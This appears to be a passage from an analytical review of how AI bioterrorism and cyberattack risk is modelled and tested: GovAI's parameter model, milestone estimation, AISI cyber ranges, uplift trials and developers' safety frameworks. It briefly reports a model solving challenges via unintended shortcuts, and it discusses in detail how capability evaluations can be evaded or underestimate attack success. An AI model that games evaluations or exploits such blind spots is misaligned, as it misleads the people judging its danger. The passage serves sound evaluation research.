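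Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that hold up under the whole range of things an attacker might know. Their cases show convincingly that fixed probabilities can lead a government to defend the wrong target, but not that probabilities are useless for describing an attacker's choices. For plans A and B, they work out the probabilities themselves (60% for B and 40% for A) after specifying what the attacker can learn, and they say that such modelling is possible. They object to models that leave out how attackers decide. It therefore matters whether a model of AI risk lets the number of people who attempt an attack change when the attack becomes easier.

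### GovAI's six parameters

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the AI governance non-profit GovAI, is the most detailed public attempt to estimate bioterrorism risk from AI test results. It covers only attacks in which up to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. It leaves out larger groups, state programmes and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so the total biological risk from AI would be higher than its estimate.

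The model multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

| Parameter | Meaning | Evidence, as Righetti rates it | Can tests of an AI model inform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, actors | People with a given education and enough money | High | No |
| *L*, laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Low | Yes, through laboratory trials |
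| *O*, operational success | Share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police | Medium | Partly, through graded plans |
| *R*, radicalisation | Share who would try in a given year | Low | No |
| *E*, escalation | Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | Low | Partly, through expert review |
| *D*, damage | Deaths if it does | High | Partly, through the same review |

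Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. Three thresholds connect the parameters to tests. An AI model crosses the "Lab Coach" threshold if, in a randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can produce a virus within three months by 10 percentage points. It crosses "Ops Coach" if it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. The model crosses "Virus Discovery" if most of a panel thinks that a design produced with its help could probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19.

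The evidence for the parameters includes interviews, past terrorist plots and comparisons with other fields. For instance, Righetti checks the estimates of laboratory success against error rates in surgery, and uses heists and assassination attempts to help estimate operational success.

Persistence has a large effect on the estimate of laboratory success. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so only 8% of those willing to spend a month would spend a year. The median answers in a survey Righetti draws on imply that 63% of science graduates' successes would come from people who kept going for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate by much, an AI model would have to help the far larger number who quit within six months. This is a good reason to limit the trial to three months, because a model that only helped dedicated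 people finish a little sooner would do badly in it.

### What the estimates depend on

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make a known virus today, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000, and that a lone attacker has a 0.15% chance of causing an epidemic in a given year (0.02–1.4%). If an AI model crossed the Lab Coach and Ops Coach thresholds and nobody added safeguards, these figures would rise to 981,000 people and 1.05% (0.15–12.75%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, or to 52,000 if the model also crossed the Virus Discovery threshold.

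The next table multiplies Righetti's best guesses for each group to show where the sevenfold rise in risk comes from.

| Group | Laboratory success | Would try, per million per year | Attacks per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates (150,000 people) | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 6 → 12 |
| Science graduates (20 million) | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 1.6 → 34 |
| Others (200 million) | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.5 → 10 |
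| **All** | | | **8 → 57** |

About one attack in five becomes an epidemic, which gives yearly chances of an epidemic of 0.16% and 1.1%, close to the full simulation's results. Experts pose most of the risk today, but with AI, science graduates would pose more than half of it.

A laboratory trial could measure the values in the second column, but those in the third are guesses. Righetti assumes that twice as many non-experts would try if AI made success more likely, and no test of an AI model can show whether that is right. Without this assumption, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7%, roughly four times the present level instead of seven times.

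Even the number of people who would currently attempt bioterrorism is very uncertain. Past attempts with biological agents suggest a rate of about 0.01 per million science graduates a year, while Righetti's comparison with assassination attempts on US presidents gives about 0.1. Some of the experts and forecasters surveyed gave answers as high as 100, which Righetti thinks is unreasonable. Public records also miss attempts that police stopped quietly or that attackers abandoned. For one toxin, public records show about one US case every three years, but some specialists believed the true number was more than ten a year. Righetti suggests that governments could narrow the range with private data.

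The doubling is also Righetti's main concession to the critics of DHS, because it lets the number of attackers respond to the chance of success. Righetti sets the size of that response by judgement and leaves a formal link between the two to future work. The link matters because the effects of more attackers and a higher chance of success multiply. According to Righetti, if science graduates' laboratory success rose to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness to try rose, to one per million, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. Both changes together would bring the figure above 100,000.

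The Ops Coach threshold, by contrast, has no visible effect on the results, because operational success stays the same. Righetti reasons that people who succeed in the laboratory today are unusually capable, so they are also likely to succeed operationally. With AI, less capable people would succeed in the laboratory, and the model's help with planning would roughly make up for their lack of ability. That is plausible, but it means the headline increase doesn't show how much passing the planning test matters.

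Righetti puts operational success for non-experts at 50% in the text but at 26% or 33% in the tables. The results tables label the lower figures as the share who would get caught or stopped, but the arithmetic works only if they are success rates. The calculation above uses 26%.

The figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of the simulation, whose 90% range runs from 146 to 35,000. The average is much higher because a few very bad possibilities pull it up. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the average is about four times the median. The average is the better figure for weighing the costs of a safeguard against the lives it would save.

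Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. They had read a draft with Righetti's numbers, so their answers aren't independent. Righetti describes the group medians as similar, which is true relative to the enormous ranges. But the median expert estimated a much smaller effect from AI, with expected deaths rising from 5,000 a year without AI to 7,000 with a model past the first two thresholds. Righetti's estimate is an increase of 12,000. Righetti values those 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, and by the same method 2,000 would come to less than $20 billion. Six people can't settle which estimate is closer, but their answers support Righetti's estimate of the overall risk better than the estimate of what AI adds.

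The model is simpler and more open than the DHS assessment. Righetti publishes absolute figures, and readers can change any parameter in an online calculator. The escalation estimate is less open because it relies heavily on private conversations.

### Asking experts for the overall risk

Some of these answers come from a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters by Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They also asked directly for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert answered 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

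These figures aren't directly comparable to Righetti's, because they cover all human-caused epidemics and a higher number of deaths. As with cyber risk, asking experts for an overall estimate lets them account for how attackers and governments would react, but it doesn't show which step they expected AI to make easier. When Righetti compared answers to the narrower questions, estimates of laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude, and some people seem to have misunderstood the questions. The same could be true of the overall question, where it would be harder to notice.

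Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach the stated test result before 2030. Later testing showed that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

This does not necessarily mean the risk is now 1.5%, because experts who thought the result was years away were probably imagining a model that was also much better at other things, in a world where more people knew how to use it. Now that a model has passed so early, they might reasonably decide that the test was easier, or less informative, than they had assumed. The laboratory trial that Musheno cites gives some support to that view, because it found that models from mid-2025 made no significant difference. In Righetti's model, changing the estimate of laboratory success would take a trial in which people do the laboratory work, and a written test would not be enough.

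## Whether stage scores predict whole attacks

SaferAI's cyber model and Righetti's bioterrorism model both produce an estimate for a whole attack by multiplying estimates for its parts. Researchers can check this kind of calculation by measuring the parts and the whole separately. They have done this with AI agents on ordinary computer tasks, and less directly with simulated cyberattacks and with novices in a laboratory.

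### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) wanted to estimate how often a model would complete a task it almost always fails. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs 10,000 runs on average to see one success. The team instead divided each task into milestones and started the model at each one as if it had already completed the earlier ones. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues explain in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that the estimate for the whole task is essentially the product of the milestones' success rates, as in SaferAI's model.

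If a task has four milestones, each with a 10% chance of success, the whole task succeeds 1 time in 10,000. But running each milestone 100 times should produce about ten successes per milestone, which is enough for a rough estimate.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, mostly puzzles involving logic, mathematics and short programs, in which each step needed the result of the previous one. They ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and graded the whole runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The true success rate then fell outside the 97.5% interval estimated from the milestones for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

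The method misses successes because it counts only runs that pass every milestone in the planned order. A model may instead succeed by doing the steps in another order, skipping one, recovering from a wrong intermediate answer, or finding a route that the evaluator didn't think of. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method, and they expect the bias to be worse in open-ended work such as debugging a large program, where one could sensibly start in several places.

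Grading by the final answer is closer to a real attack, since a thief who gets the data doesn't have to show the intermediate steps. An evaluator who treated the top of a milestone interval as a safe upper limit could therefore be badly wrong. But the results come from only ten puzzles and 2024 models, so they can't show how large the error would be for a cyberattack.

Phuong and colleagues also had a fallback method for estimating success on milestones that a model never passed. At each step, a human expert went down a ranked list of the model's possible next actions and chose the first that seemed likely to help. If the expert chose number *i* on the list, the method multiplied the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Even when the expert always takes the model's first choice, this halves the estimate at every step, leaving about one in a million after 20 steps. Højmark and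 colleagues found that these estimates had little relation to the true success rates and were always too low.

### What a failed attempt costs

Attackers can also try again, and how much that helps depends on how much progress they lose when they fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has four stages, each with a 10% chance of success per attempt, and that the attacker can make 100 attempts in all. With these same stage scores, the chance of finishing the attack is just under 1% if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but over 99% if the attacker keeps every stage already passed.

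Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, apply this reasoning to one of DeepMind's results. Two early Gemini models had failed all ten unguided runs at each of a task's four milestones, and Phuong and colleagues had put the chance of success in one complete try below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts a model could make before that record no longer showed, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing was at most 1%. If a failure erases all progress, the answer is at least 169 attempts, which a computer-assisted proof raises to 185. If a failure erases nothing, it is 10. (An attempt here is one try at one milestone.)

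These limits also assume that there is no alternative route, that the model never does better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, and that attempts don't share a hidden cause of success. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the milestone tests don't check any of these assumptions, and they cite Højmark and colleagues' results as a reason for doubt.

What happens after a failed step is especially important in computer intrusions. On an unmonitored network, a stolen password still works after the intruder fails to get into the next machine, so the intruder can try again. If a defender notices the failure, changes the passwords and removes the intruder, the intruder has to start again from near the beginning. The same stage scores could therefore imply a high risk to a company that doesn't monitor its network and a low risk to one with an alert security team.

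### Simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges measure whole attacks more directly. The next table shows results on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network. They come from AISI's April 2026 post and a later one, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Average steps completed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
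| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not stated | 3 of 10 |

The average number of steps a model completes is a poor guide to how often it finishes the whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a failed step ended the run, a model that averaged 16 steps would pass each step about 95% of the time and finish about a fifth of its runs. Opus 4.6 finished none of its runs. This could be bad luck, since a model with that finishing rate would have no complete runs about 9% of the time, but it could also be because a few hard steps stop most runs.

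Results for other models give some support to the second explanation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from such a stall whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

The same post compares the ranges with AISI's narrower tasks, which test one skill at a time. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, but on "The Last Ones" it only got as far as the older Opus 4.5. Another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading models for cyber skills. So models that score similarly on individual skills can perform differently on a whole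 attack. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence, because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks.

Even nearly perfect scores on long single tasks don't guarantee success on a whole attack. AISI has six narrow tasks that it estimates would each take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. But it finished the attack chain "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, in only 3 of 10 runs.

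Some of those failed attempts might have succeeded with more computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a run improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. A failure to finish therefore shows only what the model could do with the computing power it was given.

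A whole-attack test can also leave later stages untested. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the test did not measure its skill with industrial systems. Starting the model beyond that point, as in the milestone method, would have tested that skill. The later version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

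### A harder network

Both of those ranges were undefended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gave results for Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder, but it failed every time on Zero Energy, so doing well on a weakly defended network was not enough to predict success on a better defended one.

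*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI gave the models only a goal, and they formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

For this generation of models, scores on one important part of an attack rose along with scores on the whole attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test in which GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown software flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. This agreement is some evidence that stage scores predict whole attacks, but two models are too few to establish a general rule.

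In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router also gave the models an unintended route to protected internal systems, so they could skip breaking into the outward-facing machines. If AISI had scored every planned stage separately and multiplied the results, it would have included a stage that the models didn't need.

The range is still easier than many real targets. Its machines had automated protection, but no human or AI responded to the attack. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent updates. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

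Defenders who respond could greatly reduce a model's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose a model never fails a step, but at each of 32 steps a defender has a 5% chance of noticing and removing it. If those chances are independent, the model completes the attack only 19% of the time. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and Zero Energy implements only part of that plan.

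### Steps that depend on one another

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues for testing connected steps because a model can do well at separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, and still fail when it has to put them in order, choose between routes or recover from its own mistakes. A test of a single task usually hides this problem because the evaluator supplies a clean starting point. In a connected attack, a model that misreads the network early may spend hours acting on the error.

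The company builds its scenarios from real incidents. It turns the attackers' decisions into an attack tree, a diagram of the routes to a goal and the conditions each step requires. It then creates a new network to match the tree. Evaluators can test a single task, a path along one branch, or a whole campaign with several possible routes. They also record how a model fails, for example by taking the wrong branch or planning an action that the state of the network makes impossible.

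This design answers part of Højmark and colleagues' objection, because a campaign can succeed by more than one route. However, the tree contains only routes that Irregular thought of. The design also addresses two gaps in other test suites, as some scenarios have monitoring tools that react to the model and some have simulated employees who may or may not fall for a deception.

Irregular's post gives no scores, so readers can't tell how often models pass the tasks but fail the campaign. If a model passes the tasks but can't combine them, its task scores make it look more dangerous than it is. Irregular concludes the opposite, writing that tests of single tasks conceal failures to combine skills "and therefore underestimate operational risk". Task scores would underestimate the risk when a model finds a way around a task that it can't do.

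Irregular concedes that simulations are artificial, that its measures of accumulating errors are coarse, and that it doesn't yet fully test groups of agents working together. It also keeps the scenarios private, so outsiders can't check them.

An open alternative is *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab. Its tasks cover breaking in through web applications and what an intruder does afterwards, and leading AI systems already complete some of each kind. With an open range, anyone could repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on a cyberattack. They would run a model from a prepared start at every stage, run it through the whole attack, and compare the product of the stage scores with the actual success rate.

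### Chatbots and agents

An AI model can also affect an attack by helping a person carry it out. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this effect, which AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked through three attack chains that involved networks, operating systems and software flaws. Only half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

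Aguirre and colleagues found no clear uplift in completing the chains. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds, but the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. When both groups score close to zero, a trial can't show much about how AI affects completion, because a model could help people considerably without enabling them to finish.

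Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. If a later stage stops nearly everyone, doubling the number of people who pass the first one adds very few completed attacks, so an evaluator who had tested only the early stages would have expected too many completed attacks.

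Results on the later questions are harder to interpret. If AI helps weaker participants through the early questions, those who reach the later ones with AI will on average be less skilled than those who reach them without it, so comparing the two groups would understate AI's usefulness late in the chain. Refusals may also have reduced the measured benefit. Half the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

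A RAND retest published in June 2026 had a very different result. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with almost no cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process froze.

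The retest used newer models and ran them as agents that ran commands, read the results and tried again. In the trial, a person had to ask a chatbot the right question, judge the answer and apply it. The retest removed most of that work, so its result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models. To find out, RAND could run the 2025 models as agents, or give new participants the 2026 models as chatbots.

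The retest also included no novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, which is reasonable given how simple their prompts were. One result may slightly overstate the agents' ability, because a model found and used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Real attackers don't always start from the beginning either, since an earlier intruder may have left a way in.

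RAND's agents attacked passive targets with known weaknesses and, like the models on AISI's early ranges, faced no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests that include such defenders, and note that AI may be helping defenders too. They acknowledge that these tests cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

### Single tasks and a whole sequence in the laboratory

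The laboratory trial that Musheno cites allows a closer comparison of success at single tasks with success at several together. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The research non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience low-risk materials and eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. About half the participants had only the internet, and the others also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

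The table combines those results with the single-task rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The fourth row is the product of the three rates above it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| All three, by multiplication | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| **All three, observed** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** |

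Multiplying the success rates for the three tasks gives less than half the observed rate of completing all three for people with AI, and less than a fifth for people without it. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each. As in SaferAI's model, this holds only if each later rate is measured among people who completed the earlier tasks, but these rates cover all participants, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions and were counted as failures. Skilled people who kept attending were more likely to succeed at all three tasks, so successes clustered in the same few participants.

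The multiplied figures also put the AI group ahead, but in the actual results it was behind by one person, so neither ranking deserves much weight. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have been a serious hindrance or a substantial help.

Hong and colleagues therefore also monitored 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. People who reach a late step have usually passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry forward, which makes this count weaker evidence than 21 separate leads would be. A more careful analysis put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. In another analysis, devised after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

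The results resemble those of RAND's trial, with signs of help on intermediate steps but no clear effect on completion. In both cases, completion was the measure closest to the danger but also the least precise, because so few people finished. Scores for single steps gave researchers more data but couldn't show whether people who got further would have finished with more time.

People may also have used the models badly. In a commentary published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, one of the trial's authors points out that 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although pictures might have helped the models identify what had gone wrong. With more practice or better tools, people might have found the same models more useful. RAND's retest showed that a result about chatbots can quickly become outdated once an agent does the work, but a laboratory trial still depends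 largely on manual work by people.

Repeating the trial with each new model would be difficult. The trial took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's commentary proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers can run on every model.

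## Use by developers, governments and regulators

Developers release models far more often than anyone can run a laboratory trial, so they base decisions about safeguards mainly on quicker tests and expert judgement. Some of these tests draw on attack taxonomies, which the developers' industry body now recommends using.

### The industry's recommendation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) draws on discussions among experts at the Forum's member companies. It recommends basing threat models on established schemes such as the kill chain, ATT&CK and STRIDE. Microsoft's STRIDE sorts threats into six kinds: spoofing an identity, tampering, denying having taken an action, disclosing information, denying service and gaining higher privileges. It has no stages, so it helps an analyst list what could go wrong with a system but not trace the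 steps of an attack.

The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation exists in two versions. In the PDF, dated February 13, 2026, the Forum writes that companies "should articulate clear kill chains". On its website, it writes that they "often" do, which turns the advice into a claim about current practice. The evidence for that claim is thin, since in both versions the Forum mentions only "several firms" that have made threat modelling part of their risk management. The difference in wording matters less than it might, because in both versions the Forum also advises companies to write scenarios that specify the kill-chain stages, the attacker, the techniques, the flaws exploited and the likely damage.

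The Forum only asks companies to "consider" connecting these scenarios to tests. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary software. Fixing bugs is a useful skill for an attacker, but it doesn't correspond to any stage of an attack.

Elsewhere the Forum gives a more practical list. It suggests checking whether a model does significantly better than other available resources at five tasks that hold attackers back:

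- planning an attack
- finding an unknown software flaw and a way to exploit it
- developing complex malware
- escalating privileges
- carrying out a whole attack on a well-defended target

The Forum gives "moving laterally within a system" as an example of escalating privileges, but ATT&CK lists lateral movement and privilege escalation as separate tactics. In SaferAI's ransomware estimates, the experts expected AI to help more with one than the other, which suggests that the difference matters. The Forum mentions phishing and keeping a foothold only as possible parts of the whole attack.

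The tests that member companies cite cover this list unevenly. Of the nine benchmarks in the Forum's table, four mainly test security knowledge and none focuses on lateral movement. The companies also run private tests, so the table doesn't show everything they check.

### Google's attack-chain benchmark

Google has gone furthest in using an attack taxonomy to make decisions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the cyber level if its help with high-impact attacks would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". An alert threshold below this level gives the company time to prepare.

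Google uses the kill chain when deciding whether a model has reached the level, although the framework doesn't mention it. The company used the chain's seven stages to estimate attackers' costs and built its "key skills" benchmark from the attack-chain research by Rodriguez and colleagues.

Google DeepMind has come to rely more on the benchmark. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an earlier model was tested on eight key-skills challenges to measure how much it might help attackers, while three other sets of capture-the-flag challenges mainly tested whether it could act alone. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind dropped its other cyber tests because they added little to the key-skills results. It also commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete, multi-stage attack. The new set covers all seven attack types that Rodriguez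 and colleagues chose.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. This score put it above the alert threshold. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly. It solved none of the 13 new challenges from start to finish. Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level and released it, keeping safeguards in place as a precaution.

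Solving none of the challenges is only weak evidence that a model can't solve them, especially if it had few attempts. Google makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model fails 200 times, its true success rate on that challenge is probably below 1.5%, but after only 10 failures the rate could still be as high as about 26%.

A more serious problem is that the critical level concerns help for attackers, while the new challenges test whether the model can complete an attack by itself. Suppose a model can do the stages that account for 80% of an attack's cost but always fails at the rest. It scores zero for complete attacks, yet an attacker who hires someone for the remaining stages could save most of the money. Google acknowledges that partial automation can reduce the resources an attack requires. To rule out a large saving,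 it would need to know how far the model got in each challenge and what human help would have let it get further. The published results include neither.

Google also doesn't use the kill chain when it reports scores. It divides the Gemini 3 Pro results by difficulty, although Rodriguez and colleagues had given results by skill for an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that this model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. It doesn't give the number of challenges solved, so readers can't tell whether that number was still zero.

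One finding in that model card does reflect the original emphasis on cost. Google tested the model in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing power, and found that it did considerably worse once the company accounted for the expense, a difference that a solve rate alone would not have shown. An attacker with a large budget might not care about the expense, but even with a lot of computing power the mode showed no sign of greater capability.

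Google has tightened access to its later models. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Gemini 3.6 Flash has enhanced safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, first to a select group of cyber defenders. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat models, the critical level and how much misuse its safeguards cover in separate sections.

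Gemini 4 Carbon followed under similar limits. The main result reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) is a score of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of work with software vulnerabilities. The score indicates how useful the model might be to defenders, but not how it would perform at the other stages of an attack.

### Google's biology tests

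For biological and other unconventional weapons, Google asks whether a model would give attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional severe harm. Google DeepMind had experts divide attack scenarios into stages and summarise what someone could learn about each stage from the internet alone. The experts then tried to get more information than that from Gemini 3 Pro.

This design uses the stages well, because a model may add nothing at one stage and a lot at another. But Google published only overall findings. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the model mostly saved time, and its answers lacked the detail an attacker would need. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card similarly concludes that the model's instructions were not complete enough "for critical stages", without naming those stages. Google therefore seems to have based its conclusion on a bottleneck, but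 outsiders can't check whether it chose the right one.

The alert threshold for these weapons has also moved. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it, and Google at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level. In September 2025, Google revised its framework to reflect real-world harm more directly, and the later Gemini 3 Pro was rated below the alert threshold. This lower rating doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was less helpful to an attacker, because it did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on one set of biology questions and showed no significant change on a virology test.

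In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would cause "significant but not severe harm". This fills a gap for biological and chemical attacks, which could kill people without reaching the severe scale. Version 3.1 has no equivalent level for cyberattacks.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

The next table compares the four companies. Its cyber thresholds are those the Frontier Model Forum quoted in 2026, and companies sometimes revise them.

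| Developer | Cyber threshold | How it has grouped cyber results | Use of stages in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Help that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | By difficulty | Experts test each stage, but Google publishes overall findings |
| OpenAI | Model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | By benchmark | Five named stages, with results for each in 2025 |
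| Anthropic | Model can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks | By type of puzzle | Mostly grouped by kind of task |
| Meta | Model can break into a well-protected company network by itself, among other outcomes | By benchmark | Threat scenarios for harmful outcomes |

None of these cyber thresholds names a kill-chain stage or an ATT&CK tactic, though OpenAI's relies on the idea of a bottleneck. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model that was very good at exploiting flaws but couldn't finish an attack might therefore count as High at OpenAI and still fall below Google's critical level. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release.

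In biology, OpenAI's stages clearly shaped its tests but had less influence on its decisions about when safeguards were necessary, since the company applied safeguards to ChatGPT agent without waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

Anthropic's cyber threshold gives examples from several parts of an attack, including unknown flaws, complex malware and network intrusions that are hard to detect. But the company's tests have not followed those divisions. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 groups cyber tests by common capture-the-flag (CTF) categories, such as web, cryptography, reverse engineering and network. A reader would learn that a model is good at cryptography puzzles, but not whether that skill would help it get into a network or stay there.

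Anthropic uses ATT&CK more after a model's release, to classify the activity of banned accounts, than in testing before release. These classifications could improve the pre-release tests. For example, if lateral movement distinguishes the riskiest users, Anthropic has a reason to report how well a new model performs it.

The security company Airbus Protect (2026) wrote that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a group of defensive partners because of the model's claimed ability to carry out complex, multi-stage attacks. A high score for any single tactic would have been a much weaker reason for the restriction.

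Meta works backwards from harmful outcomes. Its three cyber outcomes are an automated break-in at a company with good security, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws before defenders can fix them, and widespread economic damage from fraud. The fraud outcome is unusual because it involves deceiving people, which gets little attention in most cyber tests. In its 2025 framework, Meta also used outcomes for chemical and biological weapons, and said it would stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of its catastrophic scenarios.

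Meta's public tests don't match these outcomes closely. The Frontier Model Forum cites Cybench and CyberSecEval 4, among other benchmarks. The ATT&CK-based test in the CyberSecEval series could help Meta find gaps in a model's refusals, but it can't show whether the model can break into a well-protected company.

Microsoft, another member, comes closest to setting a threshold that separates the stages of an attack. At its "medium" level, a model can partly automate choosing and planning an attack on a generic target, "but not execution". The division is rough, but a developer could test it directly by scoring planning and execution separately.

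The Forum finds that nearly all the companies treat finding unknown flaws as a major warning sign, which makes sense because one such flaw can expose many targets at once. However, most intruders can also get in with known flaws or stolen passwords. A developer that focuses on unknown flaws might therefore overlook a model that is much better at everything an intruder does after getting in.

The thresholds are also vague about degree. The Forum notes that companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or as good security in a target. Stage scores can't remove this vagueness, since someone still has to decide how large an improvement has to be to matter.

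### What government testers publish

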